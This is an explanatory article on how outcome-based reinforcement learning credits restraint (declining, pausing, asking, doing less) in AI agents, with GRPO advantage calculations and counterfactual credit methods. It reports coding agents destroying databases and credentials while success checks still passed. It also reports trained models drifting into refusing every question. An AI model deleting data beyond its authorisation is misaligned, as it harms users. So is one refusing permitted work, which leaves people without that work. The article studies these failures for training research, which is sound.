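# Credit assignment for restraint in agentic reinforcement learning

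## How an agent is rewarded in training, and what counts as restraint

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make well-graded behaviour more likely. Developers first applied the method widely to language models in 2022 and 2023, to bring single replies closer to what people preferred. They then used it to improve the models' mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Since about 2024 they have also used it to train agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. An agent can delete a file or cancel a booking, so it matters whether training also teaches restraint, meaning decisions to decline, pause, ask or do less than the agent could.

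### The training loop

Training adjusts the policy, which is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given what has happened so far. In the older kind of training, the policy receives one prompt, writes one reply, and the episode ends. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the situation of an agent, which takes many steps in an environment that changes as it acts and that it can only partly observe. The paper also divides an agent's actions into text, which a person or program reads and which leaves the environment unchanged, and tool calls, which fetch information or change something. A question to the user counts as text and a deletion as a tool call.

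A coding agent in training typically receives a description of a bug and a copy of the software in an isolated container. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and runs tests until it submits a solution. *SERA* (2026), a paper on coding agents, calls one complete run a rollout and the full record of its actions, observations and reasoning a trajectory. After the run, a program grades the result, most simply with a 1 if the tests pass and a 0 if they fail. This grade is an outcome reward. Developers could also score the steps along the way, but *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that such scores are expensive to define and collect, and agents commonly train on the final score alone.

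A score of 1 carries little information by itself, since every attempt at an easy task may earn it. What the training procedure uses is the advantage: how much better an attempt did than the average alternative. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates that average with a second model, usually about as large as the policy. DeepSeek's researchers did away with the second model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO has the policy attempt the same task several times and takes the group's own average as the baseline. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

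$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose that two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If six of the eight pass, a pass is worth only +0.58 and a failure costs 1.73. If all eight pass, or none does, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.

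The update then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote in a trajectory if that trajectory's advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by moving away from the policy that produced the attempts, and a penalty keeps the new policy near a reference model. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question. Large groups suit the method because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt. Under GRPO, the same decision can therefore gain or lose probability depending on what the other attempts in the group did.

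Commercial training follows this outline with changes. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor trained the model behind its coding agent. Cursor samples a problem, runs a group of attempts, and updates the model, applying the final reward to every token the model produced, including the summaries it writes for itself when a task outgrows its memory. Cursor left out the division by the standard deviation, which would greatly magnify small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct. The company also added rewards for coding style and communication, penalties for clumsy tool use (such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished), and a penalty that grows with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns. The reward used to train a commercial product is so rarely based on outcome alone, and a developer could use an extra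 term like these to reward a well-timed question directly.

### One score for many decisions

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each decision in a trajectory contributed to the reward. Richard Sutton wrote his 1984 doctoral thesis on it. Basic GRPO doesn't solve it, because it gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories. Agents' trajectories are much longer, according to the survey's typical figures.

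| Setting | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Tasks on websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Uniform credit can penalize useful steps and reinforce useless ones. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) describes a search agent that begins with useful searches, takes a wrong turn later and gives a wrong answer. Training on the outcome lowers the probability of the good searches as much as that of the mistake. A successful run may also contain pointless or accidental steps, which training then reinforces. Both errors should partly average out over many groups, since a helpful step will appear more often in successes than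 in failures. But the averaging needs more attempts when more decisions share one score.

It is hard to say how much worse this gets with length. Zhang roughly calculates that the signal for each action is about a hundred times noisier over a hundred turns than in a single answer, but later adds that no universal multiplier for length exists, because the noise also depends on the baseline, on how the actions vary together and on the mix of trajectories. The figure is best taken as an illustration, but the claim that length makes the problem worse is better supported. Yin and colleagues also point out that a single reward must supervise more turns in long tasks, and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, lists sparse rewards and coarse credit assignment among the difficulties of long-horizon training.

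Trajectories can also get longer during training. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trained coding agents inside two existing software frameworks, the average number of tool-calling turns per validation task rose from 69.9 to 106.7 in one framework and from 63.6 to 76.9 in the other. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to predict a coding agent's reward before the run is over, because the agent earns a verifiable reward only after a long, resource-intensive sequence of tool calls. Several groups, including Yin's and Tao's, have devised ways to credit individual turns.

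Long runs make credit assignment hard, and so does the difficulty of checking individual steps. A program can often check a line of algebra, but it can check few of an agent's intermediate steps. One of Zhang's examples is whether asking the user for clarification was helpful, which depends on the context and on who is judging. Agents also act on incomplete information, so a step that looks bad afterwards may have been the best available at the time. A few decisions determine the outcome while most are routine, and often nobody can tell which were decisive until the run is over. A decision to hold back tends to combine all of these problems, since it is usually one step among dozens, it depends on something the agent cannot see, and no test can show whether it was wise.

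### Four forms of restraint

Declining means not carrying out a task, or the rest of it, and giving the reason. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of when agents should not act, includes a case in which a user wants a briefing based on a document that should be the approved 2024 draft. The version is listed as 2024 in the file's own data but as 2025 in the official registry. An agent that declines reports the conflict and does not write the briefing.

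Pausing means delaying a consequential step until some condition holds. Liu and colleagues describe a traveller who tells an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent can wait to cancel until it has found the seat. The leading models they observed cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and left the traveller without a flight.

Asking means letting a person decide. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents tidy a directory of five files: two pieces of trash, two project files, and an old settings file with the only copy of the credentials for a live system. In their account, a cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest.

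Doing less means using a narrower method to finish the task, or finishing only the part that the user clearly authorised. In the same directory, an agent that deletes the two trash files and leaves the other three alone is doing less, whether or not it asks the user anything.

The forms overlap, since an agent that asks a question and waits for the answer has also paused. Deferral means handing a decision to a person, and it includes both asking and waiting for approval. Abstention usually means declining to answer or to go on, although Liu and colleagues also use it for clarifying questions and any withholding of a critical action. Their rules on what does not count as abstention are useful for every form of restraint. Under these rules, an agent has not abstained if it cancels the flight and then apologises, or if it stops halfway without saying anything.

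Restraint also differs from inability. An agent that leaves a file alone because it lacks permission to delete it, or never worked out how, has shown nothing about its judgement, yet its trajectory may look much like a cautious one. Liu and colleagues address this by building tasks in pairs that differ in one detail, so that acting is right in one version and wrong in the other. One of their measures counts abstention only if the agent also succeeded at the version that called for action. The pairs also catch over-deferral, which is asking or declining when the agent should have gone ahead. An agent that always refuses fails every pair, as does one that always acts. Missing or broken tools are a borderline case, which the benchmark includes among its reasons to abstain. In those tasks, restraint means not improvising, for instance by not inventing the result the tool would have returned.

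Restraint also differs from refusing a harmful request. When someone asks for help with an attack, the request itself is harmful, and a developer can collect examples of such requests and train the model to refuse them. In the cases above, the user wants something legitimate. Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem of authorisation, in which the request is benign and can be fully completed without overstepping, but the agent has to infer the limits. The warning sign may be visible at the start, when an instruction is ambiguous or omits a necessary detail, or it may appear only during the work, when a tool fails, two sources disagree or a new risk emerges.

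### A failing test and a database table

Suppose a coding agent has to make one failing test pass. The test fails because the database still holds an old table of customer orders under a name the new code needs. Deleting the table takes one command and would make the test pass. The agent can see the table and its rows, but nothing in its container shows whether another copy of the data exists.

The agent can delete the table, ask the user whether the data matter, stop and report what it found while leaving the test as it was, or try a narrower fix. Asking helps only if somebody answers. A narrower fix, such as renaming the old table so that the data survive, takes more steps and may fail if other code still relies on the old name. None of the three cautious options is right in every case. If the table is unneeded data left over from an earlier test, deleting it is the sensible choice and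 asking only wastes the user's time.

The case is invented, but similar incidents have happened. Qu and colleagues cite an agent from the software company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task in 2025, and an agent running in Cursor that erased the production database of a company called PocketOS in 2026, along with the backup stored on the same volume. In one run of their own tidying scenario, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, removed every file, including the credentials. The success check still passed because the trash was gone. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up to that work, notes that the standard tests of coding agents have the same flaw, since they count a task as complete whatever else the agent did on the way. Training adds another difficulty, because the container is a copy and deleting the table there harms nobody. Unless the scoring rule checks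 for the loss, the reward doesn't reflect it.

### Three claims about what training teaches

A sceptic about outcome rewards can make three claims about an agent trained on tasks like this one, and any one of them could be true even if the other two are false.

Under the GRPO formula, restraint earns no distinct credit, because the decision to ask a question has the same advantage as every other token in its trajectory. This alone does not prevent an agent from learning restraint. If questions regularly appeared in the better attempts of their groups, training would still make them more common, if slowly.

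Restraint episodes, the training tasks in which the best course includes restraint, may also be rare. In principle, one can check this by counting them. If almost every task can and should be finished without stopping, there would be little restraint to reward, even with perfect credit assignment.

The strongest claim is that outcome rewards make agents less likely to defer than they were before training, because attempts that ask or wait score below their group's average. If so, more training of the same kind would make them defer even less. Whether outcome rewards have this effect depends on what the scoring rule accepts as success, whether anyone is there to answer the agent's question during training, and how the other attempts in the group turned out.

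## What a reward for the final result gives to asking, stopping and doing less

Suppose the coding agent with the failing test earns 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise. If it goes ahead, its expected reward is p, the probability that it succeeds. If it stops and reports the problem, the test still fails and the reward is 0. Going ahead therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is above zero, even at one chance in a hundred, and however valuable the customers' data is.

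### Why pass-or-fail grading favours guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about factual questions to explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. It compares a model to a student taking an exam with binary grading, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Whatever the model believes about which answers are right, abstaining is never its best response, because some answer has at least a small chance of earning the point. If two models know the same things and only one admits uncertainty, the one that always guesses gets the higher score.

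Kalai and colleagues point out that binary metrics give no credit for saying "I don't know", leaving out dubious details or requesting clarification. The last two are a question-answering model's versions of doing less and asking. They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining. One is SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks in which a patch either passes the tests or does not. They argue that because developers optimise for such leaderboards, models will keep guessing even if a separate test penalises it.

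Developers use the same grading in training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes the standard reward for short factual questions as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an expression of uncertainty. An agent has the same incentive to guess, but a wrong guess can destroy a database table rather than just mislead a reader.

### The threshold for acting

A developer can change the incentive by changing the three payoffs. Let a be the reward for success, −c the reward for failure and r the reward for abstaining. Acting has an expected reward of pa − (1 − p)c, which is greater than r when p(a + c) > r + c. Acting therefore pays when

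$$p > \frac{r + c}{a + c}$$

The right-hand side is the position of r on the scale from −c to a. Pass-or-fail grading gives abstention the same score as failure, which is the bottom of that scale, so the threshold is 0.

| Payoffs | a | c | r | Acting pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Failure costs as much as success earns | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
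| Failure costs nine times as much | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Abstaining counts as success | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The threshold rises linearly with r, and more slowly when c is larger. Raising c has less effect the larger c already is. With a at 1 and r at 0, a penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. Kalai and colleagues propose that the examiner choose a confidence level t, state it in the prompt, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which makes t the threshold. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also makes the chosen level, τ, the threshold, with a reward of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

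In a long run, p changes from step to step. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat stopping as an action that is available at every token and earns a fixed reward. When a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the value of continuing is the current chance of success, so their rule is to stop once that chance falls below the reward for stopping. They estimate the chance from the model's internal activations and apply the rule when the model is in use, not during training. On a set of olympiad problems where the model Phi-3 got 16% right, a version that abstained 90% of the time was right on 64% of the answers it gave, against 34% for the baseline methods. An agent can't stop as freely as a model solving problems on paper, because once it has deleted the table, stopping saves only effort.

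The formula describes what an ideal maximiser would do. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models with GRPO on multiple-choice medical questions, setting a and c to 1 and trying four values of r. The thresholds below come from the formula, and the abstention rates come from their test of about 100 questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen 4B abstained |
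|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Abstention rose with r in both models, as the formula predicts. But at the highest setting Granite declined every question, although it had answered 46.8% of them correctly before training. A model can also abstain less than the formula predicts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* rewarded abstaining as much as a correct answer, so a model that only maximised reward would have had no reason to answer. The trained model still answered almost half of the questions in one test set and nearly three quarters in another.

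One reason is that a reward gives the model an incentive to compare p with the threshold, but the model may have no good estimate of p. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, stated the scoring rule in the prompt to 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models had not trained on this rule, so the result is little evidence of what training could do, but it shows that a model can abstain often without weighing its chances.

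The training method can also make a model refuse too often. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a model trained with a penalty for errors drifts towards refusing everything. The main condition is that answering every question would lose points on average. Another is that the model decides whether to answer through a mechanism that all questions share, so losses on hard questions also suppress answers to easy ones. As answers become rare, the reward signal fades, as does the penalty that should hold the model near its starting point, and little is left to reverse the drift. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the paper's experiments stopped answering questions it could still solve.

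### One group of eight

GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the task instead of with a fixed threshold. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts to fix the failing test. Five delete the old table and pass, two try something else and fail, and one asks the user whether the data matter. Nobody answers, so that run ends with the test still failing and scores 0. The mean reward is 0.625.

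| Attempt | Number | Reward | Reward minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the table and passes | 5 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.775 |
| Tries something else and fails | 2 | 0 | −0.625 | −1.291 |
| Asks the user | 1 | 0 | −0.625 | −1.291 |

The question gets the same advantage as a botched repair. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that with rewards of 1 and 0, the update moves the policy towards the average passing attempt and away from the average failing one, by an amount equal to the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.484. If every attempt opens with the same command, that command's effect cancels. The question appears only in failing attempts, so the update makes it less likely.

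The penalty for asking grows as the agent improves. If only one of the eight attempts passes, the asking run is 0.125 below the mean, and if the other seven all pass it is 0.875 below. The penalty is therefore largest on tasks the agent could otherwise finish, and training increases the number of those. If the agent rarely asks, the habit fades slowly because few groups include a run that asks. An agent that asks once in a hundred attempts will do so in about 8% of groups of eight. This rarity also makes restraint hard to teach. On open-ended mathematics questions, the Granite model in Jha and colleagues' study abstained 0.03% of the time before training and never after it, even though the prompt invited it to. They attribute this to too little exploration, since training can't reinforce a response that the model hardly ever produces.

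A developer could give the question partial credit, r. The question's reward then differs from the group mean by (7r − 5)/8, which is positive only when r is above 5/7, or about 0.71. That is the pass rate of the other seven attempts, so the threshold is the same as before, with p estimated from the group. *TIAR* (2026) applies this by calculating the success rate among the attempts that did not abstain and adjusting the reward for abstention to match.

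Dividing by the standard deviation can undo such tuning of the reward. Suppose seven attempts pass and one asks. After the division, the asking run has an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, whether the question earned 0 or 0.9, because the division rescales any gap to the same size. Che and colleagues found the equivalent effect in groups where one attempt answers and all the others abstain. In a group of eight, the single answer gets +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, however large the penalty for a mistake. In their example, a penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only when it is at least 82% sure, but in such groups the threshold falls to 50%.

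### When restraint loses, ties or wins

In the group above, asking forfeited the task. Under pass-or-fail grading, declining does too, unless the task is impossible. In that case every attempt scores 0, so declining is neither penalized nor rewarded. In an environment without a simulated user, every question or wait for approval also forfeits the task. Training then pushes the agent away from restraint, and does so more strongly as the agent gets better at passing.

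Often, doing less leaves the score unchanged. An agent that renames the old table passes the test, and so does one that deletes it. In the directory-tidying scenario, an agent that removes only the two pieces of trash passes the same check as one that removes all five files. If all eight attempts in a group pass, or all fail, the advantages are all zero and the group has no effect on the model. Bay and Yearick estimate from recorded solve rates on about 215,000 mathematics problems that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight. When some attempts pass and others fail, training reinforces careful and careless passes alike.

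With no difference in reward, training does not favor the careful habit, which can drift as other updates change the model. In a simple policy with one adjustable score for each option, whichever passing habit is more common at the start becomes more dominant. Suppose the agent deletes the table 60% of the time, renames it 20% of the time and fails otherwise. Each update raises a passing option's score in proportion to how often the agent chooses it, so deletion gains three times as much as renaming, although both earn 1. A language model is far more complicated, and the reward alone does not determine which way its habits will move.

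If two actions earn the same reward when they pass, a difference in how often they pass is enough to make training favour one. For example, if renaming passes 80% of the time because other code sometimes relies on the old name, and deletion passes 95% of the time, training favours deletion.

A reward for the final result reinforces restraint when restraint raises the chance of passing. Suppose the task is to export a report, the request omits the date format, and the hidden tests accept only one of two formats. Four attempts guess, and two of them pass. Four others ask a simulated user, get the answer and pass. The mean reward is 0.75, so each attempt that asks gets +0.25, while those that guess average −0.25. Training will make asking more common without a separate reward for it. Training can also reinforce pausing. If a flight-rebooking task is scored on whether the traveller ends up with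 a seat, an agent that finds a new seat before cancelling the old flight will score better than one that cancels first.

However, adding a simulated user would not give the agent an incentive to ask about the database table. If the user replies that the data are unneeded, the agent deletes them and passes, as it would have done without asking. If the user wants to keep them, the agent has to use the narrower fix, which may fail. As long as the score is the test result, asking can only lower the agent's chances of passing. Outcome rewards can therefore teach an agent to ask what the user wants built while discouraging it from asking what it is allowed to destroy.

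| Form of restraint | Training discourages it when | Training is neutral when | Training encourages it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | another attempt could pass | no attempt can pass | the scoring rule accepts a justified refusal |
| Pausing | nobody gives the approval, or time runs out | acting at once passes just as often | acting too early can spoil the result |
| Asking | nobody answers, or the answer rules out the easiest way to pass | the answer changes nothing that the score measures | the answer supplies a detail that the score checks |
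| Doing less | the narrower method passes less often | both methods pass equally often | the extra changes break something that the score checks |

### Costs of length

Developers often make long runs less rewarding, which can favour stopping early or doing less. The simplest method is to subtract a small amount k for every step, and Cursor's length penalty is of this kind. If finishing the task would take m more steps, continuing gives more reward on average only when the chance of passing, p, is greater than r + km, where r is the reward for stopping. With a penalty of 0.005 a step and 40 steps to go, the agent does better by giving up when its chance of passing is below 20%, even if stopping gets no reward.

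Penalising each step encourages agents to take fewer steps, which is only sometimes the cautious choice. An agent that leaves three doubtful files alone avoids three deletions and scores higher for it. But asking a question takes extra steps, and so does renaming a table and checking what relied on it, whereas deleting the table takes one command. Suppose seven attempts delete the table and pass in 20 steps, and one renames it and passes in 26. With the same penalty they score 0.90 and 0.87. The careful run is only about 0.03 below the mean, but dividing by the standard deviation again gives it an advantage of −2.65. Without the penalty all eight runs would have tied, so the penalty has created a strong push towards deletion.

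If a run that reaches the step limit scores 0, the limit never makes stopping better than trying, because stopping also scores 0. But it makes questions and careful checks riskier, because they use up steps that the agent may need later.

Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for each step before it arrives. With a factor of 0.99, a success 40 steps away is worth 0.67. If stopping now earns 0.3, the agent should continue only when its chance of success is above 0.45, instead of 0.3 without discounting. If stopping earns nothing, the threshold is zero whatever the discount. A question that adds five steps is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by at least about 5% of its previous value. GRPO as DeepSeek defined it applies no discount, since every token gets the same advantage.

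GRPO does have a less obvious length effect, because its original formula divides each attempt's contribution by the number of tokens in it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a short failure therefore receives a larger penalty per token than a long one. An agent that stops to ask after 2,000 tokens and scores 0 would get ten times the penalty per token of an agent that struggles on for 20,000 tokens and fails.

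Papers disagree about how much the effect matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on incorrect responses contributed significantly to longer outputs. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little influence on GRPO training because the contributions of good and bad attempts roughly balance. It also argues that the bias is more pronounced in GSPO, a variant that weights each response as a whole. Even if ordinary attempts balance, training could still discourage asking if nearly all the runs that ask are short and score 0. Developers can avoid the problem with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that drops the division by length and standard deviation.

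### Would a better outcome score solve this?

In principle, the fault lies in the test rather than in outcome rewards themselves, because a good score would penalize deleting needed data. Suppose deletion always passes the test and earns 1, but with probability h it destroys something valuable, which lowers the reward by H. Its expected reward is then 1 − hH. If asking earns r, deletion has the higher expected reward only when h is below (1 − r)/H. With H at 10 and r at 0.5, the agent should ask whenever the risk is above 5%.

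The score also needs to credit asking, as well as penalise harm. If the table in the group of eight was needed and each deletion now scores −1, the mean falls to −0.625, the five deletions get −0.375, and the asking run gets +0.625. But the two failed repairs also get +0.625, so the agent learns to avoid deletion without learning that asking is better than a failed repair. If the question scores 0.5, it gets about +1.06 and the failed repairs about +0.56.

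Unlike a test suite, the grader would also have to check everything the agent could have changed, including tables and files unrelated to the task, by comparing its state before and after the run. This is feasible in a container, where a simple comparison of the database would catch the missing orders, but it is much harder for an email the agent has sent or a backup on another system. The grade would also depend on whether the user wanted the data. Inspecting the container can't settle that, so whoever writes the task has to decide it in advance. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their framework, which can't assess errors that depend on context outside the prompt and the reply.

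The score also needs to reflect how large the harm is. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harms, but they reject this as impractical because those harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. They use stated confidence levels instead, and accept that these may be somewhat arbitrary. Their scheme also treats all errors as equally bad, which is tolerable for trivia questions but much less so for an agent that can make a typo or irreversibly delete something.

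Finally, the grader has to tell a necessary question from a needless one, or the agent can collect the credit by asking every time. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) did this in *Abstain-R1* by labelling each written question as answerable or not. Their model earned 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and a further 0.7 for correctly identifying what was missing. It lost 1 point for abstaining on an answerable one. When they removed that penalty, abstentions on answerable questions rose from 20.4% to 36.2%. An agent's task would need the same kind of label for each decision that might call for restraint, and a task author can supply labels only for the dangers they have thought of. Even with those labels, a score based on what happened penalises a reckless deletion only in the runs where it does damage, and there may be very few of those if the harm is rare.

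## Giving credit for an action that was not taken

If a coding agent deletes a table that somebody needed, the damage can show up in the record of the run, where a careful scoring rule can detect it. If the agent asks first and the user keeps the table, the record contains the question, the answer and a few extra steps, but not the damage that was avoided. Credit for the question has to come from a comparison with what would have happened without it, and training methods differ mainly in where they get that comparison.

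### Advantage needs a worse alternative

Reinforcement learning states the comparison as

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where s is the situation and a the action. Q(s,a) is the average final reward when the agent takes that action and then carries on as it normally would. V(s) is the average final reward from that situation over everything the agent might do, weighted by how often it does each thing. Suppose the agent asks with probability q and otherwise deletes the table. V(s) is then a mixture of the two Q values, and the advantage of asking works out as

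$$A(s,\text{ask}) = (1-q)\,[\,Q(s,\text{ask}) - Q(s,\text{delete})\,]$$

Asking gets credit only if deleting scores worse on average, and the agent can learn this only from runs in which deleting caused harm and the score reflected it. The factor 1 − q also shrinks the credit as the agent asks more often. An agent that always asks gets no credit for asking, however many tables it has saved, so the reward no longer keeps the habit from drifting.

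### A loss once in a hundred deletions

Suppose that deleting the table always passes the test and earns a reward of 1, but one time in a hundred somebody needed the data and the scoring rule subtracts 10. The average reward for deleting is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−9) = 0.9. If the rule gives 0.95 for asking a question instead, asking is better by 0.05.

In a group of eight deletions, the probability that none causes a loss is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Every attempt then scores 1, and the model learns nothing from the group. Adding a question to the group provides a comparison, but it is usually misleading. With seven deletions and one question, the possible results are as follows.

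| Deletions that cause a loss | Chance | Question's reward minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | −0.044 | −2.65 |
| One | 6.6% | +1.206 | +0.36 |
| Two | 0.2% | +2.456 | +0.57 |

Without the division, the question's advantage averages +0.044, which has the right sign and matches the formula's prediction of 7/8 × 0.05. With the division, it averages about −2.44, because the many groups without a loss each lower the average a lot and the few groups with a loss raise it only slightly. GRPO in its original form would therefore train this agent to delete, even though asking scores higher on average.

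Dropping the division, as Cursor did for its own reasons, corrects the average reward but doesn't reduce the noise. The reward for a single deletion has a standard deviation of about 1, twenty times the difference that training must detect. It takes roughly 1,600 deletions to reliably distinguish their average from 0.95, and about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one loss.

Trajectory-level credit also separates good steps from bad ones poorly in ordinary work. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, used GPT-6 Astra to label the turns of recorded coding runs as correct or incorrect, then trained a small model with GRPO. After ten updates, 44.14% of the correct turns and 45.30% of the incorrect ones had become more likely. Ten updates is little training, and the labels came from a model, but one would expect this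 result early in training if every turn shares its run's score.

### Older answers from teams of agents

Researchers who trained teams of cooperating agents met the same difficulty decades ago, because they couldn't tell from a team's result what each member had contributed. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed difference rewards around 2000. The trainer records the team's result, replaces one agent's action with a fixed default while keeping everyone else's the same, works out the result again, and gives that agent the difference as its reward. An agent whose action changed nothing gets zero even if the team won. Zhang notes that the trainer has to get the second result either by running the environment again or by using a model of it.

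The choice of default action strongly affects how much credit an agent gets for restraint. Suppose somebody needed the table and the agent asked. If the default is deletion, the agent earns 0.95 − (−9) = 9.95 for asking. If the default is to do nothing, the test fails but the table survives, so the default scores 0 and the agent earns 0.95. With this second default, it would earn the same 0.95 even if the table were worthless. Only the comparison with deletion gives the agent credit for preventing the loss.

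In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues replaced the fixed default with the agent's own usual behaviour, in a method called counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA). They train a critic, a model that estimates the team's future reward from the situation and everybody's actions. For each agent, the critic estimates the value of every action the agent could have taken, including the one it took, while its teammates' actions stay fixed. The trainer averages these estimates, weighting each by how likely the agent was to choose that action, and subtracts the average from the value of the action taken. The trainer doesn't need to replay the situation with other actions, because the critic estimates their results.

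With a single agent there are no teammates to hold fixed, so COMA's formula reduces to A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). The critic is still useful because it can estimate the value of a deletion that never took place, but the estimate is accurate only if the critic has trained on scored runs in which deletions lost data. COMA also evaluates every alternative action, which suits agents that choose among a few moves better than a language model that can write any command.

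In 2019, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues reversed the question with hindsight credit assignment, which estimates how likely it is that the agent took an action, given the outcome. Their method trains a second model to estimate this probability, h, and divides it by π, the probability the agent gave the action at the time. A ratio above 1 means the action is more common among runs with that outcome, so it receives a correspondingly larger share of the outcome's reward.

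Suppose the agent asks in one run out of eight and deletes in the rest. It never asks in runs that end in a loss, so the ratio is 0 for asking and 1/(7/8), or 1.14, for deletion. Multiplying these ratios by the average loss across all runs, 0.0875, correctly assigns a loss of 0.1 to deletion and none to asking. Among the runs that end well, the agent asks in 12.6%, compared with 12.5% of all runs. This difference is the only evidence of restraint in the good runs, and the second model would need a very large number of them to detect it.

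### Crediting single turns of a language model

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adapt the hindsight method to language models as HCAPO. Instead of training a second model, they show the agent's own model the successful final state after a run and measure the probability it now assigns to the words of each action. They divide each score by the run's average, limit extreme values, and multiply by the run's reward. They then normalise the product across the group and add it to the usual GRPO advantage. HCAPO raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.6% under GRPO to 91.4% in ALFWorld, a set of household chores in text, and from 66.1% to 73.8% in WebShop, a simulated online store. The scoring pass took about 8% of the training time.

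HCAPO would do little to credit a question that ends a run. Under pass-or-fail grading a failed run has a reward of 0, and multiplying that by any hindsight score gives 0. A precaution in a successful run might fare worse than an ordinary step. If the agent checks for a backup, finds none, renames the table and passes the test, the passing test alone gives little reason to think the check was necessary. Tan and colleagues classify steps with low hindsight scores as redundant, and their WebShop agents finished in about 5.8 steps, against 7.8 under GRPO. They cancel negative hindsight terms in successful runs, so a check would lose credit relative to other steps but would not be punished. They trained on chores, shopping and search questions, so the effect on precautions is a guess.

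Comparing runs that reach the same point and then act differently is more promising. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GACA, which mixes two kinds of credit for every step. One comes from the usual comparison of whole runs. The other, local credit, comes from the earlier method GiGPO, which compares the rewards that followed steps where different runs saw the same observation. GACA gives local credit more weight when the agent's response was surprising under the model's own probabilities. The weight is 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1, where c is the response's surprise relative to the run's average. GACA reached 96.88% success in ALFWorld, against 93.05% for the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the weights among the steps of each run cut success to 88.54%, so it matters which steps get more local credit.

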